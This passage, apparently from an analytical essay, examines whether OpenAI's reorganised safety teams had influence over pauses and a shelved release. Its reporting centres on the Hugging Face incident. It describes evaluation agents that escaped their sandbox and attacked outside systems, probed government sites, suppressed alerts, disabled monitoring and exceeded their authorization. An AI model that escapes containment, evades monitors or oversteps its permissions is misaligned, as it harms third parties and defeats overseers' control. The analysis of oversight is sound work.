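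The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the team still exists than about who does the work. OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025, so the change may also have been smaller than the headlines implied. OpenAI now divides the work by subject, so one expert can follow biological risk from the first test to the final safeguard, which should produce advice that engineers can use. But no single team now sees all the risks, which can combine, for example in a model that is good at both hacking and AI research.

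Jain's authority over these leaders matters more than the team's name. If she decides their pay and assignments, OpenAI has something close to the hybrid described earlier. If the managers of the existing teams decide, the leaders have only a dotted-line relationship to Jain. OpenAI has not published who decides. In either case, Jain's organization reports to an executive who also runs research.

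### The warning in May

The events that led to the July attack on Hugging Face began weeks earlier, while Heidecke still ran safety systems. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations started to communicate in May through Artifactory, a system for storing software packages. In early July they compromised that system and caused an outage. They then used another flaw to escape their sandbox, the isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face. METR separately reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

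*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the models had reached the open internet by May 26 and that an internal team noticed. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI let the evaluation run. The company later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

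This episode fits the prediction about coordinating devices better than any other. OpenAI often ran several fast evaluations at once, which produced more data than employees could easily keep up with, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. A finding can then get lost even if nobody wants to suppress it. OpenAI's plan to centralize its incident response would at least send such findings to one place.

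The May warning also complicates the criticism of the merger, because the evaluation went ahead even though safety systems still had its own head. It is not publicly known whether the team that noticed the problem belonged to his organization or whether it asked anyone to stop the test. The testers had turned off the usual safeguards to find out how well the models could hack, so they may have expected strange behavior and not been alarmed by it.

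### The pauses and the shelved release

On August 7 OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, its next model, after early evidence that it might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

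On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later explained that it had held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28 under new security requirements. Many other Astra workloads stayed on hold until they met the new standard, and OpenAI said that it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. That priority is a small but concrete sign of the safety units' influence, because other teams were waiting for the same environments.

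In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to a September 20 training run in which an agent got past internet restrictions, while the Associated Press attributed it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The News International reported that OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

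That month OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems in internal safety tests. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to a September Reuters report based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

The higher security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In Rae and Provan's classification, isolating training systems and holding back a model are physical safety work, the kind that safety professionals found hardest to get done.

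OpenAI has also changed how it handles unresolved alerts. In May, an evaluation continued despite a troubling signal. Now the company's monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. But the research team is among those that can clear an alert, and OpenAI has not described what happens if the research and safety teams disagree.

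The rule also depends on the monitors working. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. OpenAI already requires safety reviews at each stage, but in November it said only that the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If the documentation becomes mandatory and a team outside research has to approve it, the rule could keep its force after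 concern about the attack has faded.

### Did the safety teams cause the pauses?

With its safety function inside research, OpenAI stopped several things within about three months, more than critics of the merger might have expected. Glaese publicly defended the delays, saying that the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they slowed its internal development (quoted in Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). This suggests that an executive responsible for both safety and research can support a pause, at least when the dangers are obvious.

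The attack on Hugging Face could explain the pauses even if the safety teams had no influence. OpenAI had embarrassed itself, and its executives had to consider regulators, customers and future shareholders. Engineers also had to repair the training systems, which is easier when nobody is using them.

A pause after an attack that makes headlines is weak evidence that a company's safety unit has influence, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the unit has real influence or almost none. After such an attack, a company with an influential unit pauses 90% of the time, while one with a powerless unit pauses 70% of the time because its executives have other reasons to do so. A pause should then raise her estimate that the unit has influence from 50% to only 56%. If tests reveal a problem that nobody outside the company knows about, the two pause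 rates might be 30% and 5%, and a pause should raise her estimate from 50% to 86%.

By this reasoning, the shelved release is better evidence of influence than the August training pause, because the problem came up in internal tests. The Astra slowdown is probably in between, because it followed from OpenAI's own tests but came less than three weeks after the company disclosed the attack. Both decisions still came while outsiders were watching closely. The decisions OpenAI makes after a year or two without an incident will be a better test.

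The Preparedness Framework probably mattered as well, because it had set a threshold for critical cyber capabilities before OpenAI tested Astra. The people who wrote it may therefore have influenced the August slowdown even if they had since moved to other jobs. This fits Salancik and Pfeffer's observation that power can persist once it becomes part of formal rules. But OpenAI can change those rules. When it revised the framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test models specially trained to perform better in risky areas such as bioengineering.

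### Robinson's account and California's lawsuit

David Robinson, the safety report author who resigned in October, also helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He objected to "iterative deployment," in which a company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and "careful, time-consuming planning." Galbraith would count much of this as slack, so Robinson's account supports the prediction that a safety unit loses influence when releases speed up.

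Robinson blamed culture and thought that specific rules or new laws would not be enough. None of the predictions directly covers culture, and if he is right, moving the safety teams from one executive to another would change little. He resigned while OpenAI was slowing down, and the company cited its pauses and withheld models in its reply. He had written the public reports for 12 launches, so he had a good view of how each launch ended, but perhaps a less complete view of how engineers made earlier choices.

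California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the company broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. The complaint's introduction criticizes monitoring and oversight but makes no claim about how many safety staff OpenAI employed or whom they reported to. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

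The words "ignored" and "missed" describe two different failures. If staff asked to stop the evaluation and managers overruled them, the safety staff lacked power, and an independent reporting line might have helped. If nobody understood what the agents were doing, the company lacked time or expertise, and a separate reporting line would have done little. The overload Reuters described makes the second explanation plausible, but some signals could have been ignored and others missed.

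### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous and names a responsible scaling officer to make sure the company follows it. Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether the safeguards were good enough, which gave the officer more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has.

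Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, took over the role that month. He presumably understood both research and safety well, as a good integrator should. Like Glaese, though, he had a stake in the progress of research.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change weakens the case for writing a safety unit's influence into rules, since an officer can enforce only the existing policy and a company under competitive pressure can rewrite it. However, Anthropic's safety staff may have agreed with the new policy, on the grounds that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the lead to less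 careful ones.

A law would be harder for a company to rewrite, although companies try to shape laws too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in 2026. By his account, the federal government could have halted the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded one court in Washington, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state law. Wiblin accepts that the company had reason to distrust an administration that had been hostile to it. Still, the draft would have removed some of the outside demands that can make a safety unit necessary to its company.

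Wiblin also believes that companies listen to objecting staff for fear of losing people they need. In strategic contingencies theory, such staff have power because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's history gives this limited support. The company dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness soon after their leaders left, and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests that it does not consider all such staff indispensable. Threats to leave may still work without anyone leaving, and outsiders would rarely hear of those cases.

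The evidence on Google and Meta is thinner. In April 2025 Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models then available, and Obsolete cites a Fortune report that this broke voluntary commitments. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Testers may have finished their work in both cases, so a missing report is better evidence of weak outside enforcement than of a weak safety unit. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products, according to press reports at the time. This resembles OpenAI's choice to put specialists closer to development, but public reports do not show whether Meta's products became safer.

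### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI did not say who decided on the August pause, and it did not answer Reuters' question about when the two-week slowdown began. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's incident report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone argued in May for stopping the evaluation, or who answered them. The outside assessors may learn more, but such an argument would probably have taken place in internal messages, which a critic told NPR the assessors cannot read.

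Public information also gives a distorted picture, since journalists report on dissolved teams and resignations but rarely on advice that engineers took. OpenAI attracts more press attention than most of its rivals, and its former employees have talked about it a great deal, so a company that is discussed less may only look healthier.

The Next Web proposes judging OpenAI by whether it announces its next pause before someone else discovers it. This test would measure openness better than influence, since OpenAI could announce a pause that its security engineers or lawyers had demanded. To measure influence, outsiders would need to know how often the leadership overrode the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to delay a launch. OpenAI could publish that number without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
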